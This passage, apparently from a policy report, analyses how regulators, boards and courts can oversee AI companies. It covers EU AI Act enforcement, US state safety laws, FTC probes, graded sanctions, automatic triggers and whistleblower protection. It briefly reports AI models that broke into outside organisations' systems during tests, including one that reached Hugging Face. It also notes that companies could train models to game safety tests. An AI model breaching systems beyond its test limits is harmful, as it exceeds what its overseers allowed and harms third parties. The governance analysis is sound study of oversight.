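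A company can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Bringing a case does not suspend the decision, so the company has to request a suspension separately and show that it would otherwise suffer serious, irreparable harm. A full judgment can take years, so the ruling on suspension may matter more than the final one. If the judges refuse, a model could stay off the European market long after newer ones have replaced it, even if the company eventually wins. The Commission pays for its oversight of AI models from the EU's budget. The EU's law on large online platforms lets the Commission charge those companies a supervisory fee, but the AI Act has no equivalent for the makers of models.

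So far the Commission has only asked questions. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about models that had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents this as the first test of the new rules. On 5 December Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026) relayed American reports that formal proceedings could begin that month. The next day they had not begun, and the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

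The first dispute may be about whether the Act applies. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about how far the law reaches. The companies could argue that these were tests, and in OpenAI's case tests of a model it had not yet released. The Commission could answer that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and that the tests reached Hugging Face, a real company. But nobody intended them to, which complicates the Commission's answer. If a court accepts the companies' argument, the Commission will keep its power over models on the market but lose much of its power over the testing stage, when these incidents happened.

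### State laws in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

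Nobody can use SB 53 to halt a model. The attorney general can sue a developer that fails to publish or report what the law requires, makes false statements about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own framework. A court can then impose a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue works out to about $1 million every eight minutes. A lawsuit could still embarrass a company, or produce evidence for other lawsuits, as Musk's case against OpenAI did.

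The developer writes the framework that the state will hold it to, so it can also weaken that standard. It must publish and explain any major change, but it does not need permission. In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework to satisfy SB 53 and the European rules, separate from its older Preparedness Framework. Not For Private Gain calls the new framework a watered-down version of the older one. For example, the older framework covers models that OpenAI uses internally, while the new one largely covers models it releases to others. If the critics are right, OpenAI can break a promise in the older framework without risking a penalty for breaking the new one. Some critics also allege that OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex broke California's safety laws, but the audit reports no penalty.

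New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has used it yet. The legislature's original bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to replace that rule with duties modelled on California's. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers, who will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Penalties will be up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

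Federal action could undo both state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress could override them with a federal law. A company that dislikes a state's rules can therefore lobby in Washington instead of fighting the state's attorney general.

### The Federal Trade Commission and Congress

The United States has no general federal regulator for AI models. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair or deceptive business practices, so it can act if, for example, a company misleads customers about its product's safety. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from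 Anthropic's executives.

A company that objects to an FTC demand can ask the agency to withdraw it, and can refuse to comply until a court orders it to. If the FTC finds a violation, it can order the company to stop, and the company can appeal. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first offence under its general consumer protection power, but it can negotiate drastic terms. In 2021 it settled with the photo app Everalbum, which had misled users about facial recognition, and the company had to delete the models it had built with their photographs. The case shows that an American agency can get a company to destroy a model, though Everalbum was small and agreed to do so.

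The FTC's AI safety investigation may affect Anthropic's conduct before the agency orders anything. Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and change how the company designs its models, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The agency itself has become less secure. Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, so an investigation of a company may now depend on the president's view of that company.

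Congress could create a direct power over models, but the bills before it differ on who would have to go to court. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would bar companies from releasing the most advanced systems unless they joined a federal testing programme. Violators would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

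A draft bill that Anthropic circulated privately would let the government block a model only if it persuaded a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Politico published the draft on 16 October 2026. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress, and Anthropic promised to rewrite a provision that would override some state laws, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

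Whether a government must go to court before withdrawing a model determines who suffers from delay. Under the European rules, a withdrawal order stays in force while judges consider the company's challenge, whereas under Anthropic's draft the model would stay on sale while they considered the government's request. A fast judge would reduce this problem, but the requirement that the harm be "imminent" could be a bigger one. If government scientists concluded that a model had a one in ten chance of helping someone cause a catastrophe in the next two years, most people would want to stop it. But a judge might reasonably find that an unlikely harm with no specific date is not imminent.

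The best argument for a strict test is that governments can misuse a power to block models. An official who could block a model on a vague suspicion could also threaten a company over its politics or in a contract dispute. Anthropic was in such a dispute with the government when its draft became public.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In early 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can keep a company's products out of defence contracts. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government had refused any restrictions. Hegseth acted under two different laws, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*, and the two designations had different outcomes in court.

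On 27 August a federal court in California ruled that one of them was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The court found that the government had punished Anthropic for constitutionally protected speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models after delivery was itself a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

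Anthropic therefore won one case but remained under a designation. An overseer with two separate legal powers can lose one in court and keep the other, so it is much harder for an incumbent to escape by winning a single case. Having two powers also makes a bad-faith overseer more dangerous. Anthropic needed about six months to overturn the first designation, and a smaller supplier might not have survived that long.

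The California ruling also suggests that a court may strike down a penalty that a safety regulator otherwise had the authority to impose if the record shows that the regulator wanted to punish criticism. The damage would extend beyond that penalty, because a company that expects punishment for arguing with its regulator has less reason to think that good conduct will protect it.

### Tested, untested and easily reversed powers

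In the table, a power is easily reversed if the company or its board members can cancel or weaken it without first winning in court.

| Status in early December 2026 | Power | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Tested, without resistance | OpenAI's safety committee delays a model | The Foundation's board, by changing the committee's authority |
| Tested, without resistance | The Trust elects Anthropic directors | A supermajority of shareholders, probably including the founders |
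| Tested in court and upheld | One Pentagon designation of Anthropic | The Pentagon or a higher court |
| Tested in court and struck down | The parallel designation | A California court did so after about six months |
| Partly tested | The European Commission and the FTC demand information | Courts |
| Untested | The European Commission withdraws a model or fines its maker | EU courts, though the order stands unless they suspend it |
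| Untested | The Foundation or the Trust removes directors to change a company's conduct | At OpenAI, perhaps nobody directly; at Anthropic, the same supermajority |
| Untested | California's attorney general challenges a change of control at OpenAI | A San Francisco court |
| Untested | California or New York penalises a developer under its AI safety law | State courts, or Congress by overriding the law |
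| Easily reversed | The safety committee's authority to halt a release | Foundation directors, nearly all of whom also sat on the company's board in September |
| Easily reversed | Promises in a developer's SB 53 framework | The developer, by publishing a new version with its reasons |
| Not yet law | A federal power to block a model | Under Anthropic's draft, a court would have to approve each use first |

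## Penalties an overseer can afford to use

Nobody has yet forced an AI company to withdraw a model from sale, perhaps partly because doing so would also harm people the overseer is meant to protect. If the European Commission withdrew a popular model, the hospitals and businesses that had built their work on it would suffer first. A board that dismisses a popular chief executive may lose the staff who do its safety research and the investors who pay for its computers. These harms make either acting or failing worse for the overseer, so it needs a better chance of success before it will act.

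In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) describe agencies whose only effective power is to suspend or cancel a licence. Taking a television station off the air is so drastic that it is "politically impossible and morally unacceptable" for all but the most extraordinary offences, so the station can safely ignore the agency's requests. Harsher penalties can also reduce enforcement in criminal law, because juries that think death is too harsh a sentence for rape will not convict.

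A smaller penalty is easier to use. Suppose that delaying a model's release by a month is worth 30 to the overseer, a failed attempt to delay it would mean a loss of 5, and acting costs 2. The success threshold is

(5 + 2) / (30 + 5) = 0.20

In the earlier example, trying to remove the incumbent was worthwhile only if the chance of success was at least 40 per cent, and one failed attempt cut that chance to 34 per cent. At 34 per cent, the expected value to the overseer is −9 for another attempt at removal and about +5 for an attempt to delay the release. Attempting a delay would still be worthwhile after a second failure, when the chance is 26 per cent. The chance of securing a delay is probably higher than these figures, because a company has less reason to fight a month's delay than its chief executive has to fight dismissal.

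But a credible penalty may still be too small to change what the company does. Suppose the company gains 20 by skipping a safety test and would lose 40 from a month's delay. If the chance of a delay is 34 per cent, its expected loss is 13.6, so it skips the test. If the delay were two months and the company would lose 80, the expected loss at the same odds would be 27.2, and it would run the test. The overseer therefore needs penalties small enough to use and a way to increase them if the company persists.

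### The sanction ladder

Ayres and Braithwaite recommend a graded set of penalties, or sanction ladder. They draw it as a pyramid because they expect regulators to settle most cases at the bottom. The table lists their example alongside possible equivalents for an AI company.

| Ayres and Braithwaite's example | Possible equivalent for an AI company |
|---|---|
| Persuasion | A request to explain a failed test and fix the problem |
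| Warning letter | A formal notice with a deadline |
| Civil fine | A daily fine until the company complies |
| Criminal prosecution | Prosecution for hiding an incident |
| Temporary shutdown or suspension of a licence | A halt to one model or one line of research |
| Permanent loss of the licence | Withdrawal of the model, or removal of the chief executive |

The regulator starts with persuasion, turns to harsher measures if the company refuses to cooperate, and eases off once it complies. Braithwaite had interviewed and observed managers in nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies. He found that the same manager might care mostly about profit on one occasion and about doing the right thing on another. Managers who care about profit will exploit a regulator who only persuades, while those trying to do right resent being treated as criminals and stop cooperating. A regulator often can't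 tell which attitude it is facing, but starting gently and being ready to punish works reasonably well with both.

Penalties that increase in steps also make stalling less attractive. If the penalty stays the same however long negotiations last, a company can save money by dragging them out, and may win concessions too. It loses that advantage if each missed deadline brings a heavier penalty.

Ayres and Braithwaite also want a severe penalty at the top, because they think companies will settle more readily at the bottom if they fear escalation. They cite a study of 96 Australian regulators, some of which could close a business or take over a bank but hardly ever did, relying instead on quiet persuasion. They acknowledge that the study could not measure how well these agencies achieved their goals. A power may go unused because companies fear it or because the agency is too timid, and the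 same uncertainty applies to the unused powers over AI companies.

### Whether graded enforcement works

The best evidence in favour comes from American air pollution rules. The Environmental Protection Agency labels serious or repeat offenders "high priority violators" and subjects them to more inspections and larger fines. A Texas oil refinery got this label in 2011 after a closed valve caused a leak of benzene and other chemicals. Its fine for another minor release in 2012 was double what it would have been without the label. It lost the label in 2013, after making two investments in pollution control.

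Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, used records of inspections, fines and investments to model how industrial plants respond to this system. They estimated that without escalation, pollution damage would be 164 per cent higher for the same total fines, and that keeping pollution at its current level would require fines 519 per cent higher. They also found, in an earlier version of the study, that making the penalties rise more steeply would change little. These figures come from simulations, so they depend on the model being right about why plants invest. Inspectors can also measure benzene more easily than they can tell whether an AI company has been careless.

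Broader evidence also supports escalating penalties, but less clearly. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 58 studies of corporate crime and found that a mixture of interventions deterred it consistently, while single types of intervention did not. However, the interventions in a mixture do not necessarily escalate in severity.

Nielsen and Parker, in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, asked businesses how a regulator had reacted to them during investigations. They found little sign that it had become tougher or gentler in response to what the businesses did. Where it had, they found a little evidence that the businesses behaved better. In related work on Australia's competition regulator, Parker and Nielsen found that businesses managed compliance better when they saw the regulator as both strong and fair. Regulators may get disappointing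 results from a ladder of penalties partly because they seldom move to tougher ones.

American nursing homes show how companies can come to tolerate lighter penalties. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, studied 74 homes with a history of problems in the 1990s. According to its report *Nursing Homes*, the sanctions never took effect in most cases. The regulator would announce a sanction, the home would fix the problem, the regulator would cancel the sanction, and the problem would return.

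The regulator then introduced immediate sanctions for homes that repeatedly harmed residents. GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2007) examined 63 homes with a record of harm and found that fines were often nominal. McKnight's reported that nearly half of them went in and out of compliance more than once between 2000 and 2005, even after sanctions had taken effect. GAO recommended stricter criteria for ending federal payments to such homes, but the regulator declined to adopt them.

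A special programme for the worst homes has had similar results. The health department's inspector general reported in *CMS’s Special Focus Facility Program for Nursing Homes Has Not Yielded Lasting Improvements* (HHS OIG, 2025) that nearly two-thirds of participating homes improved enough to leave the programme but soon had serious problems again. The regulator relied too heavily on fines, which a home can pay without changing how it operates. It also failed to increase penalties consistently as the programme required, according to the care providers' association LeadingAge. The programme is therefore weak evidence against penalties that regulators do increase consistently. But regulators may have good reasons not to go further, since closing a home forces its residents to move.

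The refinery and the nursing homes had to do different things to escape further penalties. An AI company should move down the penalty ladder only after making a lasting change that the overseer can inspect, such as installing a system that cuts off a test when a model reaches the internet. If the company offends again within two years, the overseer should start from the rung the company last reached, so that temporary improvements don't reset the penalties.

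### Automatic triggers

An overseer that is reluctant to impose harsher penalties can commit itself in advance by tying a penalty to a measurable event. American bank regulators were similarly reluctant before 1991. GAO's *Bank Supervision* reviewed 72 cases and concluded that regulators should have taken stronger action in 37 of them. It proposed a "tripwire system", and Congress created one in 1991.

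The rules sort banks into five categories by their capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors are affected. A bank in any of the three lowest categories must produce a plan to restore its capital. Regulators must close a bank in the lowest category within 90 days unless the bank's main regulator and the federal deposit insurer both agree to a different course and record their reasons.

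The rules did badly in the financial crisis. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) counted 569 banks that fell into the three lowest categories between January 2006 and September 2010, of which 270 failed. All 270 cost the deposit insurance fund money, which the rules were supposed to prevent. The fund's median loss was 27.7 per cent of a bank's assets, compared with 29.1 per cent for the 25 banks that failed without first falling into those categories. After GAO allowed for differences in the banks' condition, the gap was still small enough to be due to chance.

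The main problem with triggers based on capital was that a bank's capital often falls only after its loans have gone bad. More than 80 per cent of the failed banks were already on a regulator's watch list, for over a year on average. GAO recommended that regulators consider triggers based on earlier signs, such as the share of loans in arrears, but the regulators did not add any. Supervisors began preparing an enforcement action against Silicon Valley Bank in August 2022 but had not finished when the bank failed the following March, according to RegReport's *Regulators, with prior knowledge of issues at failed banks, missed early opportunities* (2023). RegReport (2024) noted that the Federal Reserve's procedures often gave examiners no measurable criteria for recommending enforcement.

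Regulators nevertheless told GAO that the rules helped. The rules made it easier for state officials to close a bank when powerful people wanted them to wait. The 90-day period gave potential buyers time to examine a failing bank, which led to higher bids. Banks also held extra capital to stay well clear of the triggers. A study of only the banks that tripped the triggers would miss this benefit.

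An AI oversight body could similarly forbid a company to release a model that fails a stated test, such as a test of how much the model would help a novice make a biological weapon. The experience with banks suggests that the body should also set triggers for earlier signs of danger. In June 2026, OpenAI staff advised that a suspicious test could continue. A rule that any unexplained contact with the internet ends a test would have left them less room for judgment. Anyone who wants to override a trigger should have to publish the reasons and get the agreement of a second, independent body.

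### Permission that expires

Delay usually benefits a company that already has permission to sell a product. If that permission expires on a set date unless a regulator renews it, delay hurts the company instead.

The European Union approves the active ingredients of pesticides for limited periods, usually ten or fifteen years. In 2019 its food safety agency concluded that the insecticide chlorpyrifos might damage genes and children's developing brains, and in January 2020 the Commission refused to renew its approval. American regulators had no expiry date to rely on, so they had to withdraw permission themselves. They banned chlorpyrifos on food crops in 2021, but farming groups sued, and a court overturned the ban in 2023.

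Expiry dates are less effective if regulators can keep moving them. The EU's approval of the weedkiller glyphosate was due to expire in December 2022, but the safety assessment was late. EU law extends an approval when the delay isn't the manufacturer's fault, so glyphosate stayed on sale for another year. National governments then twice failed to reach the required majority for or against renewal, and the Commission renewed the approval for ten years. The assessment had found no critical concerns, so the extension may have done no harm. But if it had found a serious danger, farmers would have been using the chemical for an extra year.

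An AI oversight body could approve a model for six months at a time and renew the approval only if the model passed current tests. The rules should allow one short extension at most, and none if the company caused the delay. The body would also need enough staff to do the reviews on time. If OpenAI's part-time safety committee had to renew every model twice a year without staff of its own, it would probably either approve models without a proper review or block harmless ones.

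### Suspension before judgment

Some dangers have to be dealt with before a final decision is made. South Korea suspends its president as soon as the National Assembly votes to impeach, before the Constitutional Court has judged the case. Roh Moo-hyun was suspended for 63 days and then reinstated. Park Geun-hye was suspended for 91 days and Yoon Suk Yeol for 111 before the court removed them from office. While suspended, none of them could use the powers of the presidency to obstruct the case.

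In South Korea, the prime minister takes over when the president is suspended. Han Duck-soo did so after Yoon's impeachment in December 2024, but within two weeks the Assembly had impeached him too. The loss of both leaders deepened political divisions and worries about diplomacy and the economy (Khaosod English, *South Korean Prime Minister Han Duck-soo Reinstated as Acting President*, 2025). Only one of the court's eight justices voted to remove Han (Kim, *Constitutional Court dismisses impeachment of South Korean PM Han Duck-soo*, 2025). Although the Assembly lost its case, its vote kept him out of office for 87 days before the court reinstated him (The Korea Times, *Constitutional Court reinstates PM in impeachment trial*, 2025).

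An AI oversight body could suspend a model or an experiment as soon as it gave written reasons, and an independent panel could then have 30 days to confirm or cancel the suspension. Because the suspension would already be in effect, the company would also want a quick decision.

### A named successor

South Korean law determines who takes over from a suspended president, but German legislators who want to remove a chancellor must choose the successor themselves. Under the 1949 constitution, the Bundestag can vote a chancellor out only by electing someone else with a majority of all its members, a procedure called a constructive vote of no confidence. Its designers remembered the Weimar Republic, where parties of the far left and far right could combine to bring down a government but could never have formed one together.

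West Germany's opposition first used the constructive vote of no confidence in April 1972, when it tried to replace Chancellor Willy Brandt with the Christian Democrat leader Rainer Barzel. Brandt had lost his majority through defections over his treaties with the Soviet Union and Poland. Barzel needed 249 votes and got 247. It later emerged that East Germany's secret police, who wanted Brandt to stay, had bribed at least one of Barzel's legislators.

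Brandt kept his office but could not govern, because parliament rejected his budget the next day. In September he deliberately lost a confidence vote to trigger an early election, and in November his party won its best result ever. The failed attempt to remove him thus left him much stronger for a time, though he resigned in 1974 after an aide was exposed as an East German spy.

The only other attempt against a chancellor succeeded in 1982, when Helmut Kohl replaced Helmut Schmidt. Attempts may be rare because the rule prevents reckless ones, but the rule can also protect a government that no longer works, as it did in April 1972.

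A company's bylaws could similarly let the board dismiss a chief executive only if it names an interim replacement. The replacement should already have read the board's reasons and agreed in writing to defend them to the staff. OpenAI's directors had no such commitment from Mira Murati when they named her interim chief executive. However, at least 48 hours must pass between a German no-confidence motion and the vote, and a board might not want to give the chief executive that long to organise resistance. An order to withdraw an AI model could likewise name a safer one, perhaps an earlier version, for customers to use instead.

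### What to prepare beforehand

An overseer should write down its reasons, including those of members who disagree, before it uses any of these powers. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, already records disagreements between its examiners and their supervisors, according to GAO. Such a record helps a court judge whether the overseer acted fairly and makes it harder for the overseer to change its stated reasons later.

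The overseer also needs evidence that it can publish. It could prepare a full version for a court and a shorter one for staff, investors and the public, without witnesses' names or technical details that would help an attacker. Someone should check both versions with the witnesses before either is needed. Nobody had checked the memo about Altman this way, so OpenAI's directors could not easily publish it.

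Finally, the overseer should plan how essential work will continue. Before dismissing a leader, it might secure the money and computing power that OpenAI's directors lacked. Before withdrawing a model, it might keep an older one ready and give hospitals time to switch.

Preparation of this kind can make even a drastic power usable. If it cut the overseer's loss from a failed removal from 50 to 25 and the burden of acting from 10 to 5, the chance of success needed to justify removal would fall from 40 to 24 per cent. The chance left after one failure is 34 per cent, so the overseer could then credibly threaten removal again.

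### The case against easy penalties

Penalties that are easy to impose are also easy for a vindictive overseer to abuse. A regulator could delay a company's models because its chief executive had criticised the government, or hint that a donation would speed up approval. Each delay might be too short to justify a lawsuit, but a dozen could ruin a small company. Interim suspension makes this more dangerous because the overseer can get much of what it wants even if it loses the case, as South Korea's Assembly did with Han.

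Automatic rules would reduce the scope for spite, but companies can game them. A company that knows which test will block a release can train its model to pass that test without making it safer, or avoid running tests it might fail. Even without gaming, a fixed measure will miss some dangers. GAO's analysis suggests that the banks that failed without triggering the automatic rules may have had more capital than the other failed banks but less money they could raise quickly.

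Automatic rules can also stop many safe models. If 5 out of every 100 models were dangerous, and a test caught 80 per cent of them but also failed 10 per cent of the safe ones, it would block four dangerous models and nine or ten safe ones. About 70 per cent of the blocked models would be safe. Companies would complain about every safe model blocked, and politicians might abolish the rule before it had prevented a disaster.

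Delay may also increase the danger it is meant to reduce. If a careful company's model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster and a careless rival's has a 3 per cent chance, delaying the safer model may send its customers to the rival. The rival could then spend the extra revenue on a more powerful model. This problem is worst where oversight is voluntary or covers only one company, since companies without an overseer would gain from every delay.

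Time limits on suspensions protect against misuse better than the usual right of appeal, because an appeal that takes months comes too late for a company that needs to release its model sooner. If a suspension ends after 30 days unless an independent panel confirms it, and the overseer can't impose another on the same grounds, a hostile overseer can do only limited damage. The overseer has to prove its case to extend the suspension, just as the company has to prove its case to renew an expiring permission.

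Voting thresholds can also limit misuse if they match how disruptive a penalty is. South Korea's Assembly needs 200 votes to impeach a president but only 151 to impeach a prime minister. It impeached Prime Minister Han with 192 votes while he was exercising the president's powers. The court did not accept his argument that this was too few, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Constitutional Court Dismisses Han Deok-su Impeachment* (2025). The Assembly could therefore suspend an acting president with fewer votes than it would need to suspend an elected one, even though the disruption was similar. A five-member AI oversight body might let any two members suspend a release for two weeks but require four votes to suspend it for three months.

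Outside testers could make their tests harder to game by keeping some of them secret and changing them often. The overseer should treat a test that the company didn't run as one that it failed, or companies will have a reason not to look for problems.

The problem of careless rivals is the hardest. A law that applies the same triggers to every company helps, and the European Union can impose one on all companies that sell models there, wherever they are based. An overseer of a single company can choose penalties that don't drive customers away, such as stopping a dangerous experiment while leaving existing models on sale. But if a rival is beyond every overseer's reach, an overseer considering blocking a model has to ask what people will use instead. If the alternative is more dangerous, allowing the release with restrictions and closer monitoring may be better.

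## Protecting overseers and witnesses after a failed attempt

An overseer with well-chosen penalties still needs members willing to use them and people inside the company who will report misconduct. A failed attempt puts both groups at risk. Those who acted may lose their posts, as three of OpenAI's directors did in 2023, and so may bystanders, as some ministers do after failed coups. Others who watched may decide it is safer to keep quiet. The overseer then hears of less misconduct, and from outside it may look as if the incumbent's behaviour has improved.

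### The Venezuelan list

The best measurement of what retaliation does to people comes from Venezuela, where opponents of President Hugo Chávez organised three petitions for a vote on removing him. More than 4.7 million people signed at least one. The Electoral Council accepted the first, but the Supreme Court voided it, ruling that the council was not legally constituted. The court then appointed a new council with a pro-government majority, which rejected the second because people had signed it too early in Chávez's term. The third led to a vote in August 2004, which Chávez won with 59 per cent.

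A billboard in Caracas had read "Your Vote is Secret, Your Signature is Not." A pro-government legislator put the signers' names on his website. After Chávez's victory, a computer program called Maisanta spread through the public sector. Anyone with the program could enter a person's identity card number and see whether that person had signed the third petition.

Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues (2011), in *The Price of Political Opposition*, matched this list to a national household survey and compared signers with non-signers before and after the program's release. Signers' earnings fell by 5 per cent relative to other people's, and their employment rate fell by 1.3 percentage points.

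In a working paper with the same title, Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues (2009) had put the fall in employment at 1.5 points. They matched people by birth date, sex and neighbourhood, for a sample of nearly 146,000 from surveys between 1997 and 2006. The gap between signers and non-signers was stable until 2004 and changed in 2005, so people probably did not sign because they were already losing income. People who signed only the first or second petition, and whom Maisanta therefore did not identify, had no measurable loss. Those who signed the third lost about 9 per cent of their earnings. Signers also became less likely to work in the public sector, where Maisanta circulated.

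Maisanta probably doesn't explain the whole loss. People who signed the third petition were already earning about 3 per cent less, relative to non-signers, in 2003 and 2004. Employers may have used the legislator's website, or the signers' prospects may have been worsening for some other reason. The averages also don't show how evenly the punishment fell. A 5 per cent loss could mean that every signer lost about 5 per cent or that one in ten lost half their income.

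Hsieh and colleagues describe the decision to sign with a simple condition. Let T be what opposing the leader is worth to a person, P the punishment if the leader survives, and π the probability that he survives. One signature hardly affects the outcome, so a person signs only if

T > πP

The same condition can describe a witness deciding whether to speak. Suppose speaking is worth 10 to her, and she would be punished with a loss of 15 if the incumbent survived. In the earlier example, the incumbent's chance of survival was 55 per cent at the first attempt, 66 per cent at the second and 74 per cent at the third. Her expected loss is 8.25, 9.9 and 11.1, so she speaks the first two times and keeps quiet the third, although the incumbent has become no more vindictive. If legal protection cut her loss from 15 to 10, her expected loss at the third attempt would be 7.4 and she would speak.

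Venezuelans were not easily frightened at first. The third petition attracted about 3.5 million signatures, more than twice as many as the first, even though the names of earlier signers were already public. The study measures the harm to signers, not how many people the punishment later silenced.

### Sri Lanka's expelled legislators

Sri Lanka's president, Ranasinghe Premadasa, had far fewer opponents to punish. In August 1991, opposition legislators and dissidents in his own United National Party secretly gathered signatures for a resolution to remove him. During a cabinet meeting on 28 August, he received a letter from the Speaker accepting the resolution. The ministers present, including two who had signed the resolution, immediately declared their confidence in him by a show of hands.

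Two days later Premadasa suspended parliament until 24 September. During the break, 116 government members told the Speaker that they did not support the resolution and that those of them who had signed it were withdrawing their signatures. The party expelled eight members who held out. In October the Speaker announced that the resolution had too few valid signatures to proceed.

Under a constitutional rule quoted by Counterpoint, a Sri Lankan legislator expelled by his party loses his seat a month later. The eight challenged their expulsions in the Supreme Court, which upheld all of them that December. In Sri Lanka Law Reports' *Gamini Dissanayake v. M. C. M. Kaleel and Others* (1993), the court accepted that any member may decide for himself whether to sign such a resolution, but held that the eight should first have raised their complaints inside the party. One of the three judges would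 have upheld only the expulsions of the two ministers, who had deceived the cabinet.

When people trying to remove a party's leader follow the rule about raising complaints internally first, they give the leader time to act against them. OpenAI's directors kept their plan from Altman so that he would not have that time.

The party rewarded members who backed down. Sri Lanka Law Reports' *Jayatillake and Another v. Kaleel and Others* (1994) describes an understanding that those who retracted their signatures would face no discipline. The party later expelled two of them, partly for missing a vote in which it had told members to defend the Speaker. It spared two others who promised in writing not to work against its policies.

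It is less clear that any of this strengthened Premadasa. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that he stayed in power by using the threat of expulsion to discourage dissent. But Hoole, in *The 1990s*, thinks the impeachment attempt weakened his government more than any other incident. The expelled dissidents also founded a rival party. A suicide bomber killed Premadasa in May 1993, so he never faced another election.

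### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An AI company can dismiss the employees who keep outside overseers informed. At the start of October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

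OpenAI said that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not publish the details or link the dismissals to METR.

The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally, not in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the company accused her of accessing an executive's email, although it had given her that access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter on 8 October, the researchers denied leaking concerns about a new model to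 the press and worried that OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify giving outside auditors less access.

Three weeks later, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, writes that OpenAI had reportedly checked the three researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at another safety organisation. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI. According to the Democrats' letter, two employees had also warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models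 could ship on time.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have had good grounds, since safety researchers can mishandle secrets too, and a company that can't protect its secrets has a reason to shut evaluators out. But other employees will respond to what they believe happened, and someone who knows only that Korbak talked to METR and then lost his job may tell METR less. OpenAI could ease employees' fears without revealing secrets by showing its evidence to an independent reviewer whom the researchers also accepted, and letting the reviewer publish a conclusion.

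The three had not tried to remove anyone, but their dismissals matter here because a board or regulator deciding whether to act will often depend on people like them. Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone still decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. California does require companies to report serious incidents to the state, but it exempts those reports from public records requests.

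### What whistleblower law covers

Whistleblower laws usually protect certain people who report certain things to certain recipients, and a report outside any of these limits may have no protection.

| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower directive | US AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Covers breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 | A bill introduced in May 2025 |
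| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants, shareholders and directors | Employees and contractors |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law involving AI, security weaknesses, or a failure to respond to a serious danger |
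| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or colleagues with power to investigate | The company or public authorities, and the public in limited cases | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress or managers |
| Main gaps | Contractors, most other staff, reports to outside evaluators or the press | Dangers that break no rule | Reports to outside evaluators or the press |

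Under SB 53, an engineer who improves a model's coding ability and sees evidence of a cover-up may have no protection, because managing risk isn't her job. She could use California's general whistleblower law, but it mainly protects reports of illegal conduct, and much dangerous conduct in AI is legal. Senator Chuck Grassley's federal bill would close both gaps by covering all employees and protecting reports of some dangers that don't involve illegal conduct.

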